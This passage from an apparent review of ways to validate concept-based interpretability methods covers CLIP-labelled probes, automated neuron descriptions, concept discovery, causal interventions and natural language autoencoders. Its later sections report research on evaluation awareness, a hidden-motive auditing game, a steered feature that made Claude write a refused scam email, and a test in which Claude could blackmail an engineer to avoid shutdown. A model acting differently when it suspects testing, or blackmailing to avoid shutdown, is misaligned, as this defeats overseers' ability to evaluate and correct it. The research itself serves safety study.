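U-ACE therefore uses m = cos θ cos α as the concept score and s = sin θ sin α as its error. Both formulas are approximate because their derivation assumes that the network's activations are roughly a rotated copy of CLIP's vectors and that the pictures have no systematic bias.

For the striped shirt, cos θ is 0.30, which gives m = 0.29 and s = 0.26. Suppose a picture also scores 0.30 for "elevator", but the best match for that phrase reaches only 0.5. Then m falls to 0.15 and s rises to 0.83. Since CLIP's cosines are low, sin θ is close to 1 for almost every picture, so the error depends mainly on the phrase.

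The next step fits a linear model that predicts the network's score for a class, l(x), from the concept scores. If εₖ is the average error of concept k over the probe dataset, U-ACE in effect chooses the weights w that minimise

Σ [l(x) − Σ wₖ mₖ(x)]² + c Σ εₖ² wₖ²

where the first sum runs over the pictures and c is a constant. The left-hand term rewards a good fit, and the right-hand term makes weight on uncertain concepts expensive. "Elevator" has about three times the error of "stripes", so the same weight costs about ten times as much. Piratla and colleagues derive the penalty as a Bayesian prior, in which each weight starts out normally distributed around zero with a variance proportional to 1/εₖ². The result is a mean and a standard deviation for each weight, and their ratio is the concept's importance.

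The main benefit should come with long lists of concepts. In ordinary regression, each irrelevant concept has some chance of looking more important than the relevant one. If that chance is 2.3% for each, the relevant concept ranks first 32% of the time among 50 irrelevant ones, and about once in ten million times among 700. Piratla and colleagues prove that U-ACE gives the relevant concept an importance of 1 and the others 0 in the same setting. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the proof uses one noisy direction per concept for ordinary regression but the true average direction for U-ACE. That difference produces the zeros even without the penalty.

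The experiments are better evidence. Piratla and colleagues pasted a letter, U or Z, into the corner of pictures of cars and planes, and varied how well the letter predicted the class. U-ACE and the older methods all recovered how much each network relied on the letter. The researchers then added animal names to the twelve original concepts. U-ACE still ranked the original concepts high with 50 animals on the list, while the two bottleneck methods got worse with each addition.

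In another test, a network separated red and green pictures from blue and white ones, and the only concepts available were useless phrases such as "red or blue" and "blue or red". The post-hoc method gave these two phrases weights of −75.4 and 21.9, because a regression can magnify the tiny difference between CLIP's scores for them. U-ACE gave them weights of 0.1 and 0.

For networks trained on real photographs, Piratla and colleagues used a regression on human concept labels as the reference. They ranked the concepts by importance, scaled the ranks from 0 to 1, and measured how far each method's ranks were from the reference for its top 20 concepts (lower is better):

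| Method | Concept scores from | Scenes, ADE20K pictures | Scenes, PASCAL pictures | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | Human labels | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Label-free | CLIP | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Post-hoc | CLIP | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| U-ACE | CLIP | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.39 |

On scenes, with 730 concepts, U-ACE did best, and without its prior the distances rose to about 0.4. But the older methods ran with default settings. With stronger regularisation, the label-free method reached 0.12 and 0.11, which removes much of U-ACE's lead on this measure. U-ACE still has an advantage, because a user without concept labels could not have known which setting to choose.

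The bird results are poor for every method that relies on CLIP. A random ordering of the 112 attributes would score about 0.42. On average, 1.3 of U-ACE's ten most important attributes were also in the reference's top ten, compared with 0.9 expected by chance. CLIP is presumably far more reliable at telling a forest from a towel rack than at telling one wing pattern from another.

U-ACE looks more useful for suggesting problems to investigate. One experiment used 2,020 candidate words and 40 object classes with a known irrelevant cue, such as "door" for doormats. U-ACE ranked a known cue among its top 50 words for 36 of the classes. The experiment did not measure how many of the other words in those lists were wrong.

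### Describing a unit and predicting its activity

With language models, researchers usually pick a unit first and then look for the concept it matches, so the second model has to propose the concept as well as label inputs for it. Cunningham and colleagues named and scored their features with a method that goes back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). In that paper, GPT-4 described single neurons and then predicted, from the description alone, how active each neuron would be on every token (a word or part of a word). The description's score is the correlation between these predictions and the neuron's actual activity. The predictions serve as substitute labels for where the described concept occurs, which people would otherwise have to produce by reading the text.

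OpenAI announced results for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. Just over 1,000 descriptions, about one in 300, scored 0.8 or more, and the vast majority scored poorly. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, gives an average score of 0.147 for one layer. A low score may mean that the description is wrong, that the neuron responds to several unrelated things, or that GPT-4 is bad at predicting activity from a correct description. OpenAI also warned that even a high score only describes a correlation, which may fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description using the neuron's activity on them.

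Describing and scoring is now routine. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, call it the standard pipeline for sparse autoencoder features. Many researchers have replaced the prediction of exact activity with a cheaper test called detection. A language model reads the description and sorts whole passages into those that should activate the feature and those that should not. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, use both tests and two others:

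| Test | What the scoring model does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts activity on each token | Correlation with actual activity |
| Detection | Picks out the activating passages | AUC, where 0.5 is chance |
| Fuzzing | Judges whether marked tokens fit the description | AUC |
| Purity | Labels ordinary passages 0, 1 or 2 for how well they fit | Average precision when passages are ranked by activity |

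On Pythia-160M, a small language model, average simulation scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.71, depending on the collection of texts, and average detection scores from 0.66 to 0.69. These simulation scores are far above 0.147, but they come from sparse autoencoder features, a different scoring model and different passages, so the difference does not measure progress since 2023. The scores of individual features also varied considerably with the choice of passages. A detection score below 0.7 is modest, since the model only has to separate the most strongly activating passages from random ones.

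An average over features can also mislead, because counting every feature equally overstates how much of a typical activation the descriptions explain. Zhang and Wang found that the ten most frequently active features typically account for 7.8% of all activity on an input, although a sparse autoencoder has thousands of features. Across hundreds of sparse autoencoders, the features that contributed most to the activity were systematically harder to interpret than the rest.

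Researchers apply the same method to image models, using a model such as SigLIP as the predictor. *LINE* (2026) gives SigLIP a finished description of a neuron, uses it to score a set of pictures, and correlates those scores with the neuron's activity. *DUNE* (2026) does much the same with a newer version of SigLIP, on pictures not used to choose the description. The correlations tend to be lower than for text. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), one type of sparse autoencoder averaged 0.35 on bird photographs and 0.20 on a collection of everyday objects, with only 10 held-out pictures per feature.

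Some recent systems repeat the loop. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several language-model agents to revise a description based on the neuron's activity, and it gives separate descriptions to a neuron that responds to several things. It achieved higher correlations than single-pass methods on three language models.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a whole activation, instead of a single unit, in a few paragraphs. One language model turns the activation h into text, and another turns the text back into an activation ĥ. Both models first learn from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the passages that produced the activations. After this stage, the rebuilt activations account for 30% to 40% of the variance. Further training rewards the pair for making ‖h − ĥ‖² small, which raises the share to between 60% and 80%.

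This score covers far more of an activation than any one feature does, but it applies to the text as a whole. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions contain false details. For a passage about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king the passage never mentions. The wrong name may still help rebuild the activation, because it points to the right dynasty. The team therefore trusts themes that recur across neighbouring tokens more than any single statement.

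### Making new examples of the concept

A description derived from existing pictures can reflect whatever those pictures happen to share. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests each description on pictures made after the description was chosen. The method excludes neurons without a clear preference by comparing each neuron's 99th-percentile activity with its median. For each remaining neuron, it takes the 20 pictures that activate the neuron most, crops them to the active area and groups similar crops. It then uses CLIP to choose the two best phrases for each group from a fixed list.

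To verify a phrase, they give it to Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from text, and run the new pictures through the network. A neuron counts as activated if its activity exceeds the level that only 1% of ordinary pictures reach. The activation rate is

AR = activating pictures / generated pictures

The phrases "curly dense coat" and "small round beards" both came from the pictures that most activated one neuron. The first had an activation rate of 0.98 and the second only 0.26, so the test rejects the second.

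On ResNet-50, the new method's average rate was 73% over all phrases, and 86% after it discarded phrases with below-average rates. The best earlier method, CLIP-Dissect, averaged 58%, and the fairer comparison is with the 73%. All these rates are far above the 1% that ordinary pictures would give.

A high activation rate shows that pictures of the concept are enough to activate the neuron, but not that the neuron responds only to the concept. Most pictures of a curly dense coat will contain a dog, so a neuron for dogs in general could also reach 0.98. Generating pictures of smooth-haired dogs and curly-haired sheep would help to distinguish a neuron for curly coats from one for dogs, but the activation rate doesn't include such pictures. The generator is also not fully independent of the model that proposed the phrase, since Stable Diffusion processes its prompts with a text network from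 CLIP or a close relative. If CLIP associates a phrase with the wrong thing, the generated pictures may show the same wrong thing.

### Scoring consistency without a name

Another model can help check a concept without supplying a name or label for it. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) checks whether the parts of pictures that activate a concept in a network have similar features in DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. Human annotations of object parts had missed many of the network's concepts, such as a ship's mast, or divided objects differently.

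DINOv2 gives a vector for each part of a picture, and a second network sharpens these to one vector per pixel. For a picture x, the method averages the pixel vectors, weighting each by how much that pixel contributes to the concept's activation. Call the result E(x), and let S(x) be the picture's share of the concept's total activity. Then

consistency = Σ S(x) S(x′) cos(E(x), E(x′))

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different pictures. If a concept is equally active on ten pictures and each pair has a cosine of 0.5, the consistency is 90 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.45.

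The final score, called the C²-score, subtracts the consistency of a random baseline, which highlights random areas of the same pictures. Random areas have a consistency of about 0.40 when all the pictures come from one class, and almost zero when they come from all 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Without the subtraction, methods that learn separate concepts for each class could score about 0.40 even if they highlighted random areas.

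The concepts in FaCT are sparse autoencoder features built into the classifier. In a late layer, their average C²-score was 0.37, compared with 0.09 for the individual channels of the same kind of network. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also compared the scores with 38 volunteers' ratings of how interpretable each concept was, from 1 to 5. The rank correlation was positive for all 38 volunteers and above 0.7 for 20. That is decent evidence that DINOv2's similarity measurements resemble people's judgements, at least for the late-layer concepts in the comparison. Researchers can use the score to find muddled concepts but not to check a concept's name, because a direction that responds to the bodies of zebras gets the same score whether they call it "striped" or "zebra".

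### What the labelling model may get wrong

When a second model supplies the labels, a probe's score measures how often it agrees with that model, which can differ from how accurately it detects the concept. Suppose CLIP's labels for a concept are wrong on 10% of pictures. If CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to the probe's, they do little harm. A probe that is 90% accurate will agree with CLIP on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of pictures, and anyone who knows CLIP's error rate can calculate the probe's accuracy from that figure. But if the probe makes exactly the same mistakes as CLIP, it will agree with CLIP on every picture while still being wrong on 10% of them.

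The view holds only if something close to the first case is true, and training a mapping on CLIP's scores makes the second more likely. U-ACE doesn't prevent this, because α measures only how well the network can reproduce CLIP's scores, whether or not they are right. Piratla and colleagues leave the problem of concepts that CLIP hasn't learned to future work, and note that relying on such a model may limit the method in specialised fields. One warning sign is a probe that agrees with the labeller more often than the labeller is right, because such a probe must share some of the labeller's mistakes.

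Defenders of substitute labels reply that the labelling model can be audited. *ScopeSAE* (2026), for instance, uses GPT-4o to grade features and checks a sample of the grades against human annotators. An audit can also correct the result. Suppose a probe matches CLIP's labels on 92% of 100,000 pictures. People then label a random 400 of the pictures, and the probe matches CLIP's labels on 368 of these but the human labels on only 344. The difference is 6 percentage points, so the corrected concept accuracy is 86%. If the human labels are right, this correction works even when CLIP's mistakes are systematic, because a random sample contains those mistakes in about the same proportion as the full set.

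This saves more labour when the labeller is more accurate. If CLIP and the people disagree on 10% of the 400 pictures, the standard error of the corrected estimate is about 1.6 points. The 400 human labels alone would give 1.7 points, so adding the other 99,600 substitute labels barely reduces the error. If CLIP and the people disagree on only 2%, the standard error falls to about 0.7 points. For rare concepts, a random audit again contains almost no positives.

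An audit also requires people who can tell the right answer. People can identify wing colours and, with training, bone spurs, but they can't tell whether a language model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth for such beliefs. Instead, they checked that their descriptions mentioned testing more often for evaluations than for real use, and less often after they had rewritten the evaluations to be more realistic. Both results would also occur if the descriptions reflected only how much an input looks like a test.

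## The view that the network's own behaviour can do the checking

A third group of researchers checks concept mappings by experimenting on the network itself. Even without concept labels, anyone who has the network can run it as often as they like, change any number inside it and record the output. A concept mapping implies predictions about the network's behaviour, which researchers can test without labelling any inputs. For example, if a network recognises zebras by their stripes and hooves, those two concepts alone should be enough to compute roughly the right zebra score. If stripes raise the score, removing them should lower it.

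### Letting the network group the pictures

Checks of this kind can start without a list of concepts. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues argued in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) that people may fail to think of the concepts that matter. Their method, ACE, takes about 50 photographs of one class and divides each photograph three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture objects, parts and textures. It stretches every segment to the network's input size and computes its activation. ACE then uses k-means clustering to group segments with similar activations, and discards segments far from the centre of their cluster. Each remaining cluster counts as a concept, and its TCAV score measures its importance.

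The most important concept for basketball was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues then found a jersey in 48 of 50 training photographs of basketball.

One test of the clusters removed the matching segments from 1,000 new photographs, starting with the most important concept. Once the top five concepts were gone, the network misclassified more than 80% of the photographs it had originally got right. With only those five present, it reached about 80% of its original accuracy. Another test pasted examples of each class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank picture. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network assigned more than 80% of these collages to the right class, whereas guessing would be right once in a thousand times. These effects are large, but the holes in the photographs may have caused some of the errors in the removal test.

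People found the clusters coherent. Thirty participants picked the odd one out of six segments 99% of the time, compared with 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand. They agreed less about what to call the clusters. On average, 56% described a cluster with the word participants used most often for it, or a synonym.

### Splitting activations into parts

ACE offers no way back from the concepts to the prediction, because it discards some segments and records only which cluster each of the others belongs to. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, replaced the clustering with a step that can be reversed. Their method, ICE, collects the activations at every position of every picture in a table V and approximates it by a product:

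V = SP + U

Each row of P is a concept direction, S records how much of each concept is present at each position, and U is the part left over. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) makes U as small as possible while keeping every number in S and P at zero or above, so concepts can only add to each other.

In the two-number layer of the zebra example, photograph A has the activation (6, 2) and a zebra score of 4 × 6 − 2²/2 = 22. If (2, 1) is the only concept direction, the closest match is 2.8 times that direction, or (5.6, 2.8). That point gives a score of 18.5, which is 16% too low. If (1, 0) is added as a second direction, the activation is exactly 2 × (2, 1) + 2 × (1, 0), so the error disappears.

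Zhang and colleagues measure output faithfulness by this relative error and by how often the rebuilt activation leads to the same predicted class. They compared NMF with k-means and principal component analysis (PCA), which picks the directions along which activations vary most. PCA reproduced the network's output best, NMF came close, and k-means was worst.

They then showed 157 people a picture with one concept highlighted and asked which of five sets of examples it belonged to. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

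| Method | ResNet50, everyday photographs | Inception-V3, everyday photographs | ResNet50, birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | 74% | 63% | 81% |
| k-means | 66% | 45% | 79% |
| PCA | 38% | 40% | 57% |

PCA was the most faithful to the output but the hardest for people to understand. Reconstruction can therefore rule out a list of concepts that loses too much information, but it doesn't favour concepts that people would recognise. NMF's concepts are easier to recognise because it doesn't allow negative numbers, and that restriction is an assumption about what concepts are like.

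*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) applies the same factorisation to random crops of pictures. It uses every picture that the network assigns to a class, including its mistakes, because the aim is to explain the network, not the correct labels. When the network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as "shovel", CRAFT traced the error to a concept that looked like dirt and another that looked like ski trousers, which people often wear while shovelling snow.

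Some concepts look muddled because late layers merge different things that belong to the same class. In these cases, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where the concept is strongest and factorises their activations at an earlier layer to get narrower concepts. When people were shown a crop and asked which concept it fitted better, they chose the narrower one over the original about 75% of the time.

CRAFT also replaces TCAV's derivative with larger changes. It multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number m between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activation and runs the rest of the network to get an output Y. The importance of concept i is its total Sobol index:

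Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all the other m's fixed)] / Var(Y)

The Sobol index of concept i is the share of the output's variance that remains, on average, when only that concept can vary. For photograph A, the rebuilt zebra score is 16m₁ + 8m₂ − 2m₁², which gives the direction (2, 1) an index of about 0.75 and (1, 0) an index of about 0.25. On more than 100,000 pictures, removing concepts in order of Sobol index changed the output faster than removing them in order of TCAV score.

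In the paper's most useful test, participants saw some pictures with the network's answers and then guessed its answers for new ones. For a network that distinguishes huskies from wolves, they were right 62% of the time on average without explanations and 94% with CRAFT's. For fossil leaves, CRAFT raised the average from 75% to 86%. For two species of fox, the average fell from 60% to 52% with CRAFT, and no other method helped much either. A concept explanation that lets people predict what a network will do has passed a demanding check, but the result for one network is evidently a poor guide to the result for another.

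### How much of the accuracy the concepts recover

Small reconstruction errors can matter a great deal to the output, and large ones may not matter at all. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore measure how much of the network's accuracy survives. For each part of an input, they compute how closely its activation points along each concept direction, and set low values to zero. These concept scores, v(x), are all that the test keeps. A small additional network q learns to turn them back into an activation, and the original network's later layers l, which stay fixed, produce a prediction l(q(v(x))). The completeness score is

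η = (accuracy from the concept scores − chance) / (accuracy of the original network − chance)

with the best q that training can find. A score of 1 means that the concepts preserve all of the network's accuracy, and 0 means that they are no better than guessing. For a network that sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 90% accuracy, four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97. Since guessing gives 50%, that corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%.

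Completeness is scored for the whole list of concepts because a concept may not help predict the network's output without the others. Suppose a network answers "yes" when an odd number of ten independent properties are present, and each is present half the time. Knowing whether nine of them are present doesn't help predict the answer, so completeness is 0 for nine correct concepts and 1 for all ten.

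Yeh and colleagues divide the credit using the Shapley value from game theory, and call the result ConceptSHAP. A concept's importance is the amount it adds to the completeness score, averaged over every order of adding the concepts. For example, "stripes" alone might have a completeness of 0.6, "hooves" alone 0.5, and both together 0.9. "Stripes" then adds 0.6 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, so its importance is 0.5. "Hooves" gets 0.4, and the two importances add up to the joint score of 0.9.

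Yeh and colleagues also search for complete sets of concepts. Their method adjusts the directions to maximise prediction accuracy, while rewarding concepts whose closest examples are very similar and penalising concepts that resemble each other. In the film reviews, it found two concepts with mostly negative phrases and two with mostly positive ones. Appending five phrases from the most negative concept to each test review lowered the average predicted score from 0.52 to 0.10, and appending phrases from the most positive concept raised it to 0.68. Phrases that call a film awful would lower the score whether or not the concept described the network well, so this result is weak evidence that it does.

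The score also works for concepts that people have labelled. In their later overview, Yeh and colleagues suggest that users calculate it for the concepts they have chosen and label more concepts if it is low. A low score shows that the list is not enough, but a high one is harder to interpret, partly because q is flexible enough to recover information from directions that mean nothing to people.

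### Changing one concept in the input

Concepts can also predict an output without affecting it. Suppose most photographs of bicycles also contain cars, but a network has learned to ignore the cars. Its bicycle score will still be higher when a car is present. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, want to know what would happen if someone edited out the cars. They define the causal concept effect as

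CaCE(C) = E[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(C = 0)]

where "do" means that someone adds or removes the concept and leaves everything else as it was.

They first tried this on drawings of a single bar. The network had to decide whether the bar was horizontal or vertical, and the bars were red or green. Goyal and colleagues could recolour any bar, so they could measure the effect of colour exactly. When 90% of horizontal bars and 10% of vertical ones were red, the network still learned to ignore colour. The true effect was zero, but colour had a TCAV score of 1. In further experiments, they varied how closely colour went with orientation:

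| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True effect | Estimate with a generator | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 |

TCAV does not account for the size of each change, so its values need not match the true effect. Still, a value of 0.76 is misleading for a colour that the network does not use.

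The estimates in the fourth column come from a generative model. Real photographs would require one because nobody can recolour a concept in them directly. The model learns to draw pictures from a class label, a concept label and a list of random numbers that determines everything else in the picture. Changing only the concept label gives two nearly identical pictures, and the average difference between the network's outputs for such pairs estimates the concept's effect. The method also worked on photographs of bathrooms and showers with an object pasted in, estimating 0.65 for a true effect of 0.69 and 0.15 for a true effect of 0.13. A variant that edits existing pictures did worse, estimating 0.35 and 0.08.

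The generator needs concept labels for training, which brings back part of the labelling problem. It may also fail to separate concepts that usually occur together, for example by drawing a car whenever it draws a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues propose two checks: the class itself should have a large effect on its own score, and a made-up label assigned at random should have none. On coloured digits, they measured an effect of 0.152 for the class, out of a maximum of about 0.2, and 0.003 for the random label. They note that a generator can pass both checks and still be wrong.

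### Swapping concepts inside the network

Researchers can change the activation directly, without a generator. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes how Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025 with the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". Inside the model, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which activated features for saying "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". In a similar test, they asked for the opposite of "small" and replaced features for "antonym" with features for "synonym", and the model answered "little".

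This is convincing because the name "California" predicts one particular answer. If the researchers had merely damaged something important, the model might have given a wrong answer, but it would have been very unlikely to give the capital of California. The experiment doesn't show that the model always uses the state to find the capital, because the researchers also found a direct connection from the Dallas features to "Austin".

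Other interventions are less specific. When Anthropic strongly activated a feature connected with scam emails, Claude wrote a scam email that it would normally have refused to write. Anthropic concluded that such features shape the model's behaviour and don't just correlate with concepts in the text. The result does support the claim that the feature influences behaviour. But many strong disturbances could weaken a refusal, so the scam email is weaker evidence for the feature's name than the output "Sacramento" is for the name "California".

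Swaps are also possible in image classifiers. *Why Fake?* (Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas, July 2026) examines a network that classifies pictures of faces as real or fake. For each concept, the method learns a decoding direction w, which detects the concept as a linear probe does, and an encoding direction s, along which the network represents it. The researchers chose to look for 16 concepts. They gave them names such as "fake-mouth" and "real-eyes" after measuring which facial regions each one overlapped, checking whether it favoured "real" or "fake", and looking at the five pictures that activated it most.

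To test the concepts, they split each activation into a neutral part, where every concept is at its detection threshold, and a sum of encoding directions:

h = h₀ + u₁s₁ + … + u₁₆s₁₆

They then combined the neutral part of one picture with the amounts u₁, …, u₁₆ from another and ran the rest of the network. In 87% of cases, the network made the same prediction as it did for the picture that supplied the amounts. They could also correct 99.8% of the network's mistakes by adding or removing selected concepts.

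These figures are weaker evidence than they look. There are only two possible answers, and about 78% of the pictures in the test set are fake, so if the pairs were random, a network that always answered "fake" would also agree with most of the pictures. About 25 directions capture over 90% of the variance in this layer, so swapping 16 may transfer much of the activation, whatever the directions mean. Vanian and colleagues report no comparison with random directions, which would show how much of the effect depends on these particular concepts. One of the 16 was not active in any picture, yet it had a sensitivity score of 0.98 for "real". The swaps show that the 16 directions together carry most of what decides the prediction, but they provide little evidence for a name like "fake-mouth".

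### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, described in the previous section, combine reconstruction and intervention. Each consists of two language models, a verbaliser that turns an activation into text and a reconstructor that turns the text back into an activation. Both are modified copies of the model that the researchers want to explain.

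The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt with a placeholder in it. The researchers put the activation h in the place where the model would normally have the numbers for that placeholder, and the verbaliser writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor is a copy of the model that ends at the layer from which h came. It reads only the description, and a learned linear map turns its final activation into an estimate ĥ. Training minimises the average squared error

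L = E‖h − ĥ‖²

and the score is the share of variance explained, 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖², where h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder's error is 0.15, the score is 0.7.

Starting directly from copies of the model didn't work, because the verbaliser had never seen an activation in place of a word and wrote nonsense. So both copies first learn from summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, a stage called a warm start. To get these summaries, the researchers cut off passages at random points and asked Claude what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one.

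In the main training, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning favours those from which the reconstructor estimates h most closely. A penalty limits how far the verbaliser drifts from its earlier way of writing. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to estimate h better from the current descriptions. This stage raises the score from 0.3–0.4 to 0.6–0.8.

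L does not require the text to make sense to people. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions became garbled while the score went up. To test whether information was hidden in the wording of the final versions, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the text's meaning.

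The researchers also used the descriptions to intervene. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ends in "grab it". The model usually ended the second line with "rabbit", and the description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, and ran the reconstructor on both versions. The difference between the two results, Δ, gave a direction in which to push the activation at the line break:

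h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

With a large enough α, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. This worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Replacing the activation with the reconstructor's output, instead of pushing it, had no effect on Opus 4.6.

The successes may also only show that the push made the word "mouse" more likely, since the edited description contained that word. Another experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a single token and pushed the activation accordingly, and the model gave odd numbers much more often than after a push in a random direction. Since the edit didn't mention odd numbers, it probably affected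 something earlier in the computation. However, the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the team couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

In one case, the descriptions led to evidence outside the network. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions repeatedly suggested, well before the answer began, that the user's first language was Russian. The team suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples.

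Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also describes an auditing game in which an AI investigator had to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Investigators with these descriptions succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for those with other tools.

### False details in the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied the false details in the descriptions by having Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the claims that could be checked against the text and judge whether each was true. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and recurring claims were true more often than isolated ones. Both results support the team's rule of trusting recurring themes.

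If reconstruction could expose false claims, deleting a false claim should do little harm to the estimate ĥ. In tests, deleting true claims did increase the error more on average, but the results for single passages were too noisy to identify which claims were false. The rate of false claims also stayed roughly the same throughout training while the reconstruction score improved, so a better score doesn't indicate that a description contains fewer false claims. Claims about what the model is thinking can't be checked against a passage at all.

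### Measuring evaluation awareness

Nobody can observe whether Claude believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues check whether their measure changes as expected when they make that belief more or less likely. For each transcript, a language model reads descriptions of the activations at 50 random tokens of Claude's response. The transcript counts as "aware" if at least one description refers to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, and their grades matched the language model's on 97% of them.

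They first compared tests with real use. The measure flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from programming work inside Anthropic, or 4%, and both were conversations about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never said it suspected a test. According to Anthropic, the rate was 16% in a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while programming, 26% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and below 1% in real conversations on claude.ai.

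These percentages depend heavily on the rule that one mention in 50 descriptions is enough to count a transcript. If tokens were equally likely to produce a mention and did so independently, a rate of 26% per transcript would require a mention at only 0.6% of tokens, and 16% would require 0.35%. Looking at more tokens would raise both rates. The researchers therefore use the measure only for comparisons, and warn that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested.

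They also pushed activations in a direction associated with being tested. On all six evaluations they tried, pushing towards testing raised the measure and pushing away lowered it. But they derived the direction by comparing a prompt that announces a test with a similar one that doesn't. Adding it puts information about testing into the activations, and the verbaliser would probably report that information whether or not it amounts to a belief.

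Finally, they asked Claude to rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had made in the lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

The measure did worst on a test in which Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. There, Claude wrote that it suspected a test more often than the measure detected such suspicion. One reason is that 50 tokens are a small sample of a response several thousand tokens long. But even when the researchers looked at tokens right next to where Claude wrote this, the descriptions didn't mention the suspicion.

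## The view that methods should be tested where the concepts are known

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues noticed some of their measure's misses only because Claude had written down its suspicions, and researchers can't count on that. Some researchers therefore want every method to succeed first on data or networks where the concepts were deliberately planted. *Tracr* (2023) compares the usual practice to inventing a microscope lens without pointing it at a familiar shape.

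### The Elements dataset

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) built a dataset called Elements to test CAVs. Each picture shows four shapes at random positions, and each shape has its own colour, texture, size and brightness. The simple version has three colours, four shapes and three textures. Its 69 classes are all the combinations of two or three of these properties, such as "striped triangles" or "solid red squares". A picture belongs to every class it contains an example of.

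These definitions settle which concepts matter for each label. A network could still arrive at the labels in some other way, but the design allows few alternatives. Because every combination has its own class, a network that ignored stripes or confused circles with squares would get many classes wrong. It also can't recognise a striped triangle by detecting stripes in one place and a triangle in another. Nicolson and colleagues trained small convolutional networks, one of which reached 99.98% accuracy on new pictures, and concluded that a network this accurate must use the concepts as the definitions do. For "striped triangles", then, only "stripes" and "triangle" should get high TCAV scores.

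### What Nicolson and colleagues found about CAVs

Researchers often compute a CAV in just one layer. To see whether the choice of layer matters, let f be the part of the network between an earlier and a later layer. Two CAVs for the same concept, v₁ in the earlier layer and v₂ in the later one, are consistent if

f(h + v₁) = f(h) + v₂

for every activation h. Nicolson and colleagues prove that, for a smooth f, this requires f to be a linear function plus a function that repeats itself with period v₁. Real layers usually contain ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero. Adding 1 to an input of 2 raises a ReLU's output by 1, adding 1 to −0.5 raises it by 0.5, and adding 1 to −3 changes nothing, so no single v₂ fits all three. In experiments, even a v₂ optimised to match v₁ left an error, although ordinary CAVs matched better than random ones.

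An exact match on every input is a lot to ask, and its absence would hardly matter if the TCAV scores agreed. Sometimes they contradict each other. For "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next, although the probes for shapes were more than 93% accurate in both. To see how common this is, Nicolson and colleagues compared each layer's TCAV score with the average score of random vectors and computed

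agreement = |2 × (share of layers above the random average) − 1|

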